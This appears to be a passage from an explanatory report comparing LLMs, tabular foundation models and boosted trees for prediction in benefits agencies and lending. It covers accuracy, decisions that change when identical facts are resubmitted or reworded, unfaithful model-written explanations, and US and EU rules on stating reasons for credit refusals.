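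These results come almost entirely from one model working in a single pass, and developers have since released stronger models. Giving the LLM tools makes a bigger difference, because it can then write a short program that trains boosted trees on the table. The trees make the predictions, so the LLM does an analyst's work and doesn't decide individual cases. This is also cheaper than pasting the table into the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, which is far more than the million-token limit of the Claude models they considered and would cost about $80 per attempt even if it fitted.

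### Few labelled rows, column names and free text

The numbered columns in that experiment removed one of an LLM's main advantages. An LLM trained on medical text can use the link between high glucose and diabetes, but only if the column is called "glucose". *Do You Even Need More Data* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such background knowledge helps, using small LLMs and 24 established datasets. It reports AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With no labelled examples, Qwen3-14B scored 0.60 given only anonymous columns, 0.68 with real column names, and 0.73 with the names and a plain description of the task.

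They then gave the LLMs and TabPFN-3 Plus, a neural network built for tables, the same few labelled rows.

| Labelled rows | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

An LLM with no examples did about as well as TabPFN with 8 to 16 examples. TabPFN moved ahead somewhere between 16 and 32 examples and kept improving, while the LLMs levelled off. The scores slightly overstate how well weak models did, because Grushina and colleagues reversed any ranking that came out worse than chance before scoring it. An agency without labels would not know which rankings to reverse.

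The LLMs' lead was larger on eight industrial datasets with free-text columns, such as reviews and job descriptions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.69 from the text alone, with no examples, while TabPFN and CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, scored 0.54 after 16 examples. The letter in the invented housing claim is also free text.

Even newer LLMs can do worse than a simple model when the data has no informative names or text. In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) gave three of Google's Gemini models anonymised numbers about start-ups' product launches and asked them to predict which start-ups would raise a large funding round. Logistic regression scored 0.044 on average precision, a measure suited to rare outcomes, while the best Gemini model scored 0.034. The most capable of the three scored lowest, at 0.023. Fewer than 1% of launches led to such a round, so the order of the models could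 easily change on another sample.

### How many labelled rows a trained model needs

Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, estimated when it becomes worthwhile to train a model instead of prompting one. The error of a trained model usually falls along a curve as the number of labelled rows $N$ grows. The error of an untrained LLM, $e$, stays the same however many labels the agency collects. Setting the two equal gives the crossover $N^*$:

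$$aN^{-b} + c = e \quad\Rightarrow\quad N^* = \left(\frac{a}{e-c}\right)^{1/b}$$

Here $c$ is the error that remains however much data there is, and $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly the rest disappears. Suppose that $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.15$, and that the LLM's error is 0.25. The trained model then has a lower error than the LLM beyond $(2/0.10)^2 = 400$ rows. If the LLM's error were 0.20, the trained model would need more than 1,600 rows, and if it were below 0.15, the LLM would be more accurate at any number of rows.

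Ding's 126 students measured the errors of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on 18 business datasets. Ding compared them with models trained on the same datasets, using a companion study's curves of error against the amount of training data. In 86% of the comparisons, the model trained on the labels already available had lower error than the LLM, even with the best of eight ways of prompting. Where the curves covered the point at which the trained model overtook the LLM, that point came at a median of about 6% of the training rows. Boosted trees overtook the LLM on every dataset except one synthetic table. Putting five examples in the prompt helped the LLMs, but further examples added almost nothing.

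Ding advises businesses to collect a few hundred labels and train boosted trees. The trees would need more labels to overtake a stronger LLM, as the example shows. They would also have needed somewhat more if the students had asked the LLMs for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, a change that improved the LLMs' AUC by about 0.04 in a follow-up.

A public agency also needs labelled cases to test whether an LLM works. Measuring an error rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 of them, which is often enough to train a simpler model. An LLM may still help in the first weeks of a new programme, when no past cases exist, provided that someone checks each output.

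LLMs can also be retrained on the labelled rows, with mixed results. *BoostLLM* (2026) reports that LLMs retrained by a method borrowed from boosting matched or beat XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, at every number of examples for at least one base model. Boosted trees did better in a study at a children's hospital in Ottawa, *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (Ooi, Mitsakakis and colleagues, 2025), which predicted which children would return to the emergency department with asthma within a year. They beat three retrained LLMs, all small because privacy rules kept the records on site. The trees' F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.33 for the short written rule that the hospital was using. About 28.5% of the children returned, so flagging every child would have scored about 0.44. The hospital's rule did worse than that, which shows why simple rules also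 need to be compared with alternatives.

### Foundation models built for tables

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Like Claude in the experiment above, it takes the labelled rows and the new rows together and returns predictions in one pass. But its developers train it on artificial tables instead of text, so it has learned only to make predictions from tables, and it returns probabilities without any prose.

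These models have now overtaken boosted trees on standard tests. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer, Prior Labs, reports that the model's most accurate version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets, and beat the best method that was not a foundation model in 96% of comparisons. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that its predecessor, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Win rates measure how often a model comes first but not by how much, and a lead in the third decimal place would rarely justify replacing a system that staff understand.

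The standard tests also split rows at random into past and new cases, whereas an agency has to predict next year's claims or those from an office with no past cases in the data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on datasets split by time or group and on very large datasets. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. It accepts up to a million rows, so a national payment network would have to use a sample of its records.

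TabPFN is also harder to explain than boosted trees, which can at least be printed out. It makes each prediction by applying 220 million weights to the whole table of past cases.

### Forecasting public events

LLMs have improved much faster at another kind of prediction, which is estimating the probability of future events, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. People make these estimates on the website Metaculus, and bots can also enter its most popular contest for human forecasters, the Metaculus Cup. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, the first that an AI had won, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). A year earlier, the best-placed of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

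Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. People still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the best systems have caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July on a separate set of questions. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that LLMs have not equalled the firm's forecasters in work for clients. The firm sells human forecasts and concedes that its sample is small.

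These questions probably suit LLMs better than the numerical tables that Claude received. Newspapers and company reports discuss a stock market listing at length, but there are few similar past cases to train a model on. A benefits agency screening claims has thousands of similar past cases and no news coverage of the claimant. It could still reasonably try an LLM forecaster on a question such as how many people will apply next winter if a large local employer closes.

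## Decisions that change when the same facts are resubmitted or reworded

An LLM can give the same person different answers even when the facts stay the same. The experiments in the previous section did not test for this, because they measured only how often a model's predictions from a table were right. An answer can change for four reasons: the software picks words at random, rounding errors depend on how busy the server is, the supplier alters the model, or someone words or lays out the request differently. Any of these could have caused the inconsistent answers from New York City's chatbot for business owners.

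### Random sampling

When software draws each token from an LLM's probabilities, a setting called temperature, $T$, controls the draw by replacing each probability $p_i$ with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives "refer" a probability of 0.6 and "pay" 0.4 for the housing claim. At a temperature of 1 the software uses these probabilities unchanged, and two runs disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). At 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and two runs disagree 43% of the time. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so chance no longer affects the choice.

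### Rounding errors that depend on other users

In practice, an LLM usually isn't repeatable even at temperature 0, the setting that should make it so. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,230 because 1,234 rounds down both times, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,240 because 1,238 rounds up. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

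Many engineers assumed that the order varied because the thousands of cores in a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was mostly wrong, since a chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers over and over returns exactly the same result. The real cause is the number of requests that the server handles together:

1. The server groups requests from different users into a batch, which is larger when the service is busy.
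2. In a large batch, one core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, several cores share a sum and then add up their partial totals.
3. The two methods round differently, which slightly shifts the model's probabilities.
4. If two tokens were almost tied, the other one may now come out ahead, and all later text follows from it.

A claimant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

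Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an LLM whose weights anyone can download, at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Rewriting the server's routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 texts identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, open-source software for running LLMs. An agency that runs its own model can use the method, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier to do so.

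Even then, the agency has to keep the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips also changes answers. The problem is worst for models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

### Changes by the supplier

A supplier can replace a model, or change the software around it, without changing the name customers use for it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of such a model stays valid. Facchini asked models from five suppliers whether to invest in a start-up and how much, and varied only the name and university in the founder's description. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini sent the same 5,400 prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The pattern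 of bias had changed by more than chance would explain. Founders from elite universities still got more money, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the change. Facchini's software also did not record which model answered in 2025, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the code that requested it. But GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models from 2025 that Facchini could retest. Suppliers had retired two of the others and withdrawn the third from the service Facchini had used. They had promised between zero and six months' notice, whereas New York City's law on hiring software accepts a bias audit for up to a year.

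*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI model suppliers on what they disclose. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a fixed version that customers can request, and none lets outsiders check that the model answering is the one described in the published safety tests. Starting in May 2024, DeepSeek used the same name, "deepseek-chat", for several successive versions of its model.

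Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's behaviour in June and August under the same version name. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run when the researchers recreated the set-up in August. The paper concludes that fixing a model's weights does not fix its behaviour, because customers cannot control the supplier's serving software.

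*Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to have a decision rerun, but if a claimant appeals after a year, the agency may no longer be able to run the model that decided her case. The agency can at least detect changes early by regularly giving the model the same test questions. Sharma and colleagues sent 200 fixed questions to a hosted model at the start of each session and never combined results from before and after a change.

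### Rewriting the request

Wording and layout can change a decision even if the model and its settings stay the same. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) measured this for four typed decision models (Jev, Clef, Kev-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and three ordinary LLMs (GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B). The tasks were to classify rows from ten datasets, judge whether a table supports a claim, and spot anomalous records.

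Zhang and colleagues sent each request in its original form and then again using whichever of 21 types of rewrite suited the task. Some rewrites changed how the question was presented, for example by listing "yes" before "no" or calling the options A and B. Others changed the format of the table. A blood donor's record could be the list [21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0], with the column names given separately, or a series of sentences such as "The Recency is 21.0". The team checked that it could recover the original request from every rewrite, so no facts were lost. They also sent identical requests again to measure how many decisions change without a rewrite.

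The table gives the results for row classification. All columns except the last show the percentage of decisions that differed from the model's original decision.

| Model | Identical request | Options reversed | Options renamed A, B | Columns reversed | At least one of six table rewrites | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 17.5 | 33.8 | 52.1 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 17.6 | 31.7 | 58.4 |
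| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 22.7 | 7.6 | 19.9 | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 35.5 | 44.0 |

(Clef's software sorts the options, so reversing them cannot affect it.)

For every model, about a third or more of the row decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table. Some of that would have happened anyway. If a share $p$ of decisions changes when the team resends an identical request, then over $k$ independent repeats at most

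$$1-(1-p)^k$$

would change at least once. For Kev-27B and six rewrites this gives 3.6%, far below the 32.2% in the table, so the layout must have caused most of the changes. For GPT-6 Luna it gives 57.5%, so random sampling could explain all of its 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues ran that model at temperature 1. They ran the other two LLMs at temperature 0, and these changed at most 1.1% of row decisions when they got the same request again.

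Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, scored 80.0 after training on all the labelled rows, compared with 62.5 for the best language model, GPT-6 Luna, which was given no examples. Part of that gap comes from the missing examples. With as many labelled rows in the request as would fit, GPT-6 Luna reached 69.3 and Kev-27B 73.0, while LightGBM scored 76.0 after training on the same rows. The language models did better on the other tasks. Jev judged 89.7% of the claims about tables correctly, and Kev-27B was slightly better at spotting anomalies than the best of the trained detectors.

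### How accuracy hides changed decisions

When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the columns, Qwen3.8-27B changed 20.4% of its row decisions, but its Macro-F1 only moved from 52.2 to 52.5. In a yes-or-no task, let $a$ be the share of decisions that go from right to wrong and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{changed decisions} = a+b, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = b-a$$

Suppose a benefits agency's model gets 700 of 1,000 claims right, and reordering the columns in its input changes 180 decisions. If 91 of them go from right to wrong and 89 from wrong to right, accuracy falls only from 70.0% to 69.8%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would miss the 180 changed decisions.

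The changes nearly cancel out because they mostly affect borderline cases. A decision's margin is the gap between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities. At 0.52 against 0.48 the margin is 0.08, and at 0.95 against 0.05 it is 2.94. A rewrite that shifts the margin by 0.3 can reverse the first decision but not the second. Zhang and colleagues found that a small shift of this kind, nearly the same for every case, predicted how often the typed decision models changed their decisions. Borderline decisions are right about as often as they are wrong, so reversing a large number of them barely affects the total. (The biggest changes in Macro-F1, of about 7 points, were mostly improvements from replacing the bare list of numbers with labelled fields.)

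Two claimants could have identical records that their local offices export with the columns in a different order. If the model's output changes with column order, the agency could pay one claimant and investigate the other. It couldn't give the second claimant a reason for the investigation, because the order of the columns has nothing to do with her claim.

Every threshold separates people who are nearly the same. Under the 200-euro rule, a claim with a gap of 199 euros is paid and one with a gap of 201 is referred. But everyone with a gap of 201 is referred, and a claimant can learn the limit and check her own figure against it. Decisions that change when the same facts are resubmitted or reworded are a problem because they treat people unequally, even if the changes add no errors.

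An agency could have its software lay out every claim in the same way. This is worth doing because the system would then treat identical records more consistently. But many outcomes would still depend on a layout that a programmer chose for convenience, and nobody would notice, because no claim would ever be processed in a different layout.

### Typed decision models, fixed versions and confidence thresholds

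Agencies have several ways to make a language model more predictable, but none of them deals with every source of variation.

| Measure | Random sampling | Rounding | Supplier changes | Wording and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | removes | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Same order of additions at every batch size | leaves | removes on fixed hardware | leaves | leaves |
| Dated version from a supplier | leaves | leaves | reduces | leaves |
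| Own copy of an open-weight model | leaves | leaves | removes | leaves |
| Typed decision model | removes if it reads out probabilities directly | leaves | leaves if hosted | mostly removes the effect of option names in some models, leaves layout |

Not all typed decision models are repeatable, even though they return probabilities instead of sampling words. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when given the same questions again. Jev's design is secret, so outsiders can't tell why. GPT-6 Luna Decisions repeated every answer exactly, but reversing the order of the options changed 23% of its row decisions. At least 92% of the changed answers moved to whichever option now came first. An agency that tested this model only by resending identical requests would not have detected this effect.

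Rewording a policy can change a model's decisions more than renaming the options does. Sharma and colleagues gave Jev, a typed decision model, a written rule for ranking support tickets by priority. Its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across different wordings of the rule, more than that of any other typed decision model they tested. This is a particular concern for public agencies, because their policies are written rules that staff often rephrase.

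Keeping a copy of an open-weight model prevents the supplier from changing it, but it also means missing later improvements. Decisions can still change when the layout does. Zhang and colleagues ran Clef and Kev-27B from fixed files on their own servers, and about a third of the row decisions changed with the layout.

The agency could also send the cases with the lowest probabilities to a person. Of the quarter of Jev's row decisions with the lowest probabilities, 78% changed under at least one table rewrite, compared with 0.9% of the quarter with the highest. The probabilities are therefore a good guide to which decisions are fragile, but the agency would need many reviewers. If people handled the quarter of cases with the lowest probabilities, between 16% and 26% of the remaining decisions would still be fragile, depending on the typed decision model. If people handled half of all cases,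 between 6% and 13% of the remaining decisions would be fragile.

Ordinary LLMs are less suited to this method. Asking one how confident it is works especially badly. Among the quarter of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions with the highest stated confidence, 23% still changed. Repeating each case ten times and measuring how many answers agree with the first works better. It lowered the figure to 2.6%, but takes ten extra runs per case.

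A probability threshold also fails to catch mistakes that stay the same when the table is rewritten. In 23% of row decisions, Jev gave the same wrong answer under every rewrite, with an average probability of 0.78. The average for its stable right answers was 0.79, so no threshold could separate the two groups well.

Adding an option to the list a model chooses from can also make an existing probability threshold unsuitable. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that one extra option changed Jev's top choice in only 5–6% of cases, but a typical shift would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. An agency that pays claims when the probability of "pay" is above 0.65 would have to retest that threshold if it added "ask for more documents" to the options "pay" and "refer".

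### Disagreement between retrained simple models

A logistic regression gives the same answer to the same facts until someone retrains it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 regressions on different random samples of the Broward County data on reoffending. For one defendant all 100 gave the same prediction, while for another they split about evenly. Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict no arrest and $B_1$ predict an arrest, it is

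$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

A defendant's self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are not simple models, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so their predictions depended on which sample the analyst happened to draw.

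Simple models did much better in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 17,500 releases to build 78 points-based scores of nearly equal accuracy. The scores gave quite different weights to the same facts, but two picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The disagreements were mostly over cases close to the threshold, as they were for the language models.

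Choosing another of these scores would therefore change about 9% of decisions, while a single new table layout changed 12–23% of the language models' row decisions. The random forests were less stable than either. For half of the defendants, two forests disagreed more than 30% of the time. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different data and tasks, but it suggests that plenty of data and sensible constraints help more than a simple form. Singh and Castillo, for example, required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score.

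Retraining is also easier to control than the layout of requests or a supplier's updates. The agency decides when to retrain, and everyone assessed between retrainings is assessed with the same model. Staff can save the old model in a small file and run it again for an appeal. But the choice between equally good models remains arbitrary.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Among people who did not return to prison, this cut the share wrongly flagged from 43% with a typical single score to 28%. Among those who did return, it raised the share missed from 17% to 31%.

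A benefits agency could do something similar with a language model by submitting each claim in several layouts and referring it for investigation only if every answer is "refer". The extra requests would be cheap, since Jev cost about $16 per million decisions in the anomaly test. This would prevent some investigations triggered only by a claim's layout, but the agency would probably miss more incorrect claims.

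## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to tell applicants why they were turned down. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, according to which people benefit more from learning that a recent change of job counted against them than from hearing only that they didn't meet a lender's standards. Lenders must give a reason for every refusal, whether or not the applicant complains, so they have had to work out how to explain each kind of model they use.

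### Reading a reason off a points score

A points score is usually a logistic regression rewritten in whole numbers. The regression gives the odds that an applicant will repay, and the lender converts them to a convenient scale, such as

$$\text{score} = 600 + \frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{odds}}{30}\right)$$

Suppose a lender gives each answer on its application form a fixed number of points and refuses everyone who scores below 600. At 600 points, 30 applicants repay for each one who defaults, and losing 20 points halves the odds of repayment.

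| | Her answer | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 82% | 130 | 150 | −20 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 143 | 155 | −12 |
| Credit applications in six months | 3 | 148 | 155 | −7 |
| Age of oldest account | 9 years | 149 | 145 | +4 |
| Total | | 570 | 605 | −35 |

Her 570 points correspond to repayment odds of about 10.6 to 1, or a 9% chance of default, compared with 3% at the cut-off. The refusal letter would list her card use first, then the missed payment and the recent applications. The federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, accepts this method in its official commentary. It also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, and advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

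The reasons are easy to find and the remedy is easy to calculate because the points for one answer never depend on the others. If using less than 30% of her card limits would earn 160 points, paying down her cards below that level would bring her score to exactly 600.

Even so, the order of the reasons depends on what the lender compares her points with. If the maximum is 180 points for payment history and 160 for card use, she is 37 points short on payment history and 30 short on card use. A lender that measured from the maximum would list the missed payment first. Most lenders also keep their points tables secret, so she would see the reasons but couldn't check the arithmetic.

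### Shapley values for boosted trees

In boosted trees, the effect of one answer can depend on all the others, so there are no fixed points to read. Lenders can use Shapley values instead, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP is the best-known software for this. The share of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

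$N$ is the set of all $n$ facts about the applicant, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the facts in $S$ are her own and the rest come from other applicants. In effect, the formula adds her facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose the trees have only two inputs, card use and recent applications. They predict a 10% chance of default for typical applicants, 18% with her card use alone, 12% with her recent applications alone and 30% with both. Card use adds 8 percentage points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. Recent applications add 2 or 12, so their Shapley value is 7. The two values add up to 20, the difference in percentage points between her predicted risk and a typical applicant's.

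But a Shapley value does not measure what would happen if she changed something. With a typical number of applications, her risk would fall from 30% to 18%, a drop of 12 points rather than 7. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, she would still be refused, whereas typical card use would lower her risk to 12% and get her the loan.

SHAP values also depend on which other applicants' records supply the missing facts, and mixing records can create an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old who has had a bank account for 30 years. Because SHAP tests the original model, it avoids part of Rudin's objection to explanation tools, but it still reduces hundreds of decision trees to one number per fact.

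### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit score, invited researchers to build a black-box model of credit risk and explain it. The data covered about 10,000 anonymised applicants for loans secured on their homes, with 23 variables for each applicant. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

Rudin's group entered a model that needed no separate explanation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They sorted the variables into ten groups, such as those about late payments, and built a small points score for each. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the model is

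$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_j \beta_{kj}\,x_{kj}\Big), \qquad p = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,r_k\Big)$$

Each $x_{kj}$ is 1 if an answer falls in a given range and 0 otherwise, $r_k$ is the risk from group $k$, and $p$ is the overall risk. A loan officer can first see which group raised the risk most, then which answers in that group were responsible. The software also searches for short rules that hold for every past applicant they cover, such as that everyone with a short history and several late payments came out as high risk.

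Chen and colleagues report that this model was as accurate as neural networks. Most methods classify slightly more than 70% of these applicants correctly, so the outcome is noisy, and Rudin expects simple models to be as accurate as complex ones when outcomes are noisy. FICO gave the team a special award for interpretability.

However, one of the 23 variables summarized other risk markers, so someone had done part of the modelling before the contest began. A large lender also has records of millions of past loans, from which a complex model might learn patterns that a sample of 10,000 applicants is too small to show.

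### Reasons that an LLM writes for itself

An LLM can return a probability of repayment and a sentence explaining it in the same answer. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) checked such explanations in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using 396,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 21 facts about each. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans and gave three small LLMs no examples. All four models then predicted repayment for the remaining loans, and the researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each fact affected each model's predictions.

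| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| SHAP importance of grade (A–G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| SHAP importance of sub-grade (A1–G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| SHAP importance of loan term | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| SHAP importance of interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |

Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave an AUC of 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. Today's LLMs would probably do better than these three. But a lender usually has many thousands of past loans, and in Ding's comparison trained models overtook LLMs with far fewer examples. LendingClub's grades are also its own risk ratings, so the AUCs mainly show how well each model used a rating the lender already had.

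The models relied on different facts. Loan length was the third most important fact for LightGBM but had almost no effect on Gemma and Qwen. The same applicant could therefore get different reasons from different models, each accurate for its own model.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked each LLM whether a given fact helps or hurts an application, and compared the answers with SHAP in detail for two facts. On sub-grade, all three LLMs' answers matched SHAP. All three also answered that more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely, but SHAP showed that high levels of debt raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment. One clear mismatch is weak support for the abstract's claim that the explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, and the paper does not report how often the reasons written for individual applicants were right. Still, a lender that copied Gemma's explanation into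 its letters would sometimes tell people that their debts had counted against them when the debts had helped.

Boosted trees can also produce strange reasons. LightGBM associated a higher interest rate with a higher chance of repayment, the opposite of what a banker would expect. This is probably because the rate and the sub-grade carry much of the same information, and the trees divided it between them in an odd way. A lender could therefore accurately report the calculation by telling an applicant that their interest rate was too low, but few applicants would believe it.

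SHAP also works on an LLM, but slowly. Explaining the result for one applicant took about 440 runs of the model, according to AlMarri and colleagues' formula. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 refusals a year would need 44 million runs to explain them all. Using four random orderings of the facts also gives only a rough estimate.

### When complex models or richer data improve lending

Complex models have also brought gains. In *Consumer Credit-Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010) used decision trees to forecast which cardholders at a large American bank would fall seriously behind on payments, based on credit bureau records and customers' transactions. They estimated that cutting those customers' credit limits in time would have saved the bank between 6% and 25% of its total losses. They compared this with leaving the limits alone, so the figure does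 not show how much a simple score using the same transactions would have saved.

Better data can help a simple model just as much. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. A credit bureau score predicted default with an AUC of 0.683. A logistic regression using ten facts that the shop's website already recorded, such as device type and time of day, reached 0.696. Adding the bureau score to the regression raised the AUC to 0.736. This model, which anyone can read, improved on the bureau score alone by about 0.05, close to LightGBM's lead over Gemma.

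Some facts that predict default would be awkward to give as reasons in a refusal letter. Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case, for example, defaulted more than twice as often as others. An American lender that used this in its scoring would have to tell refused applicants whenever it was one of the main reasons. Applicants would soon learn to use capital letters, and typing in lower case would no longer predict default.

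More accurate models may not benefit every borrower. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning models on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the machine learning models.

### American law on refusal letters

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the main ones. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

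The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it is not the real one. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

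The CFPB's withdrawal of guidance documents leaves a lender that uses an LLM with the same legal duty to give reasons but less official advice on how to meet it. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that the CFPB did not fault the analysis in any of the documents when it gave notice of the withdrawal. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

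The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal letters. The rule removes disparate impact, the theory that a neutral lending policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than others. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but if they do, opponents of a model with unequal results will lose one of their main legal arguments.

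### European law on automated credit decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, with safeguards such as access to a human reviewer. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily, even if the lender is the one that finally refuses the loan.

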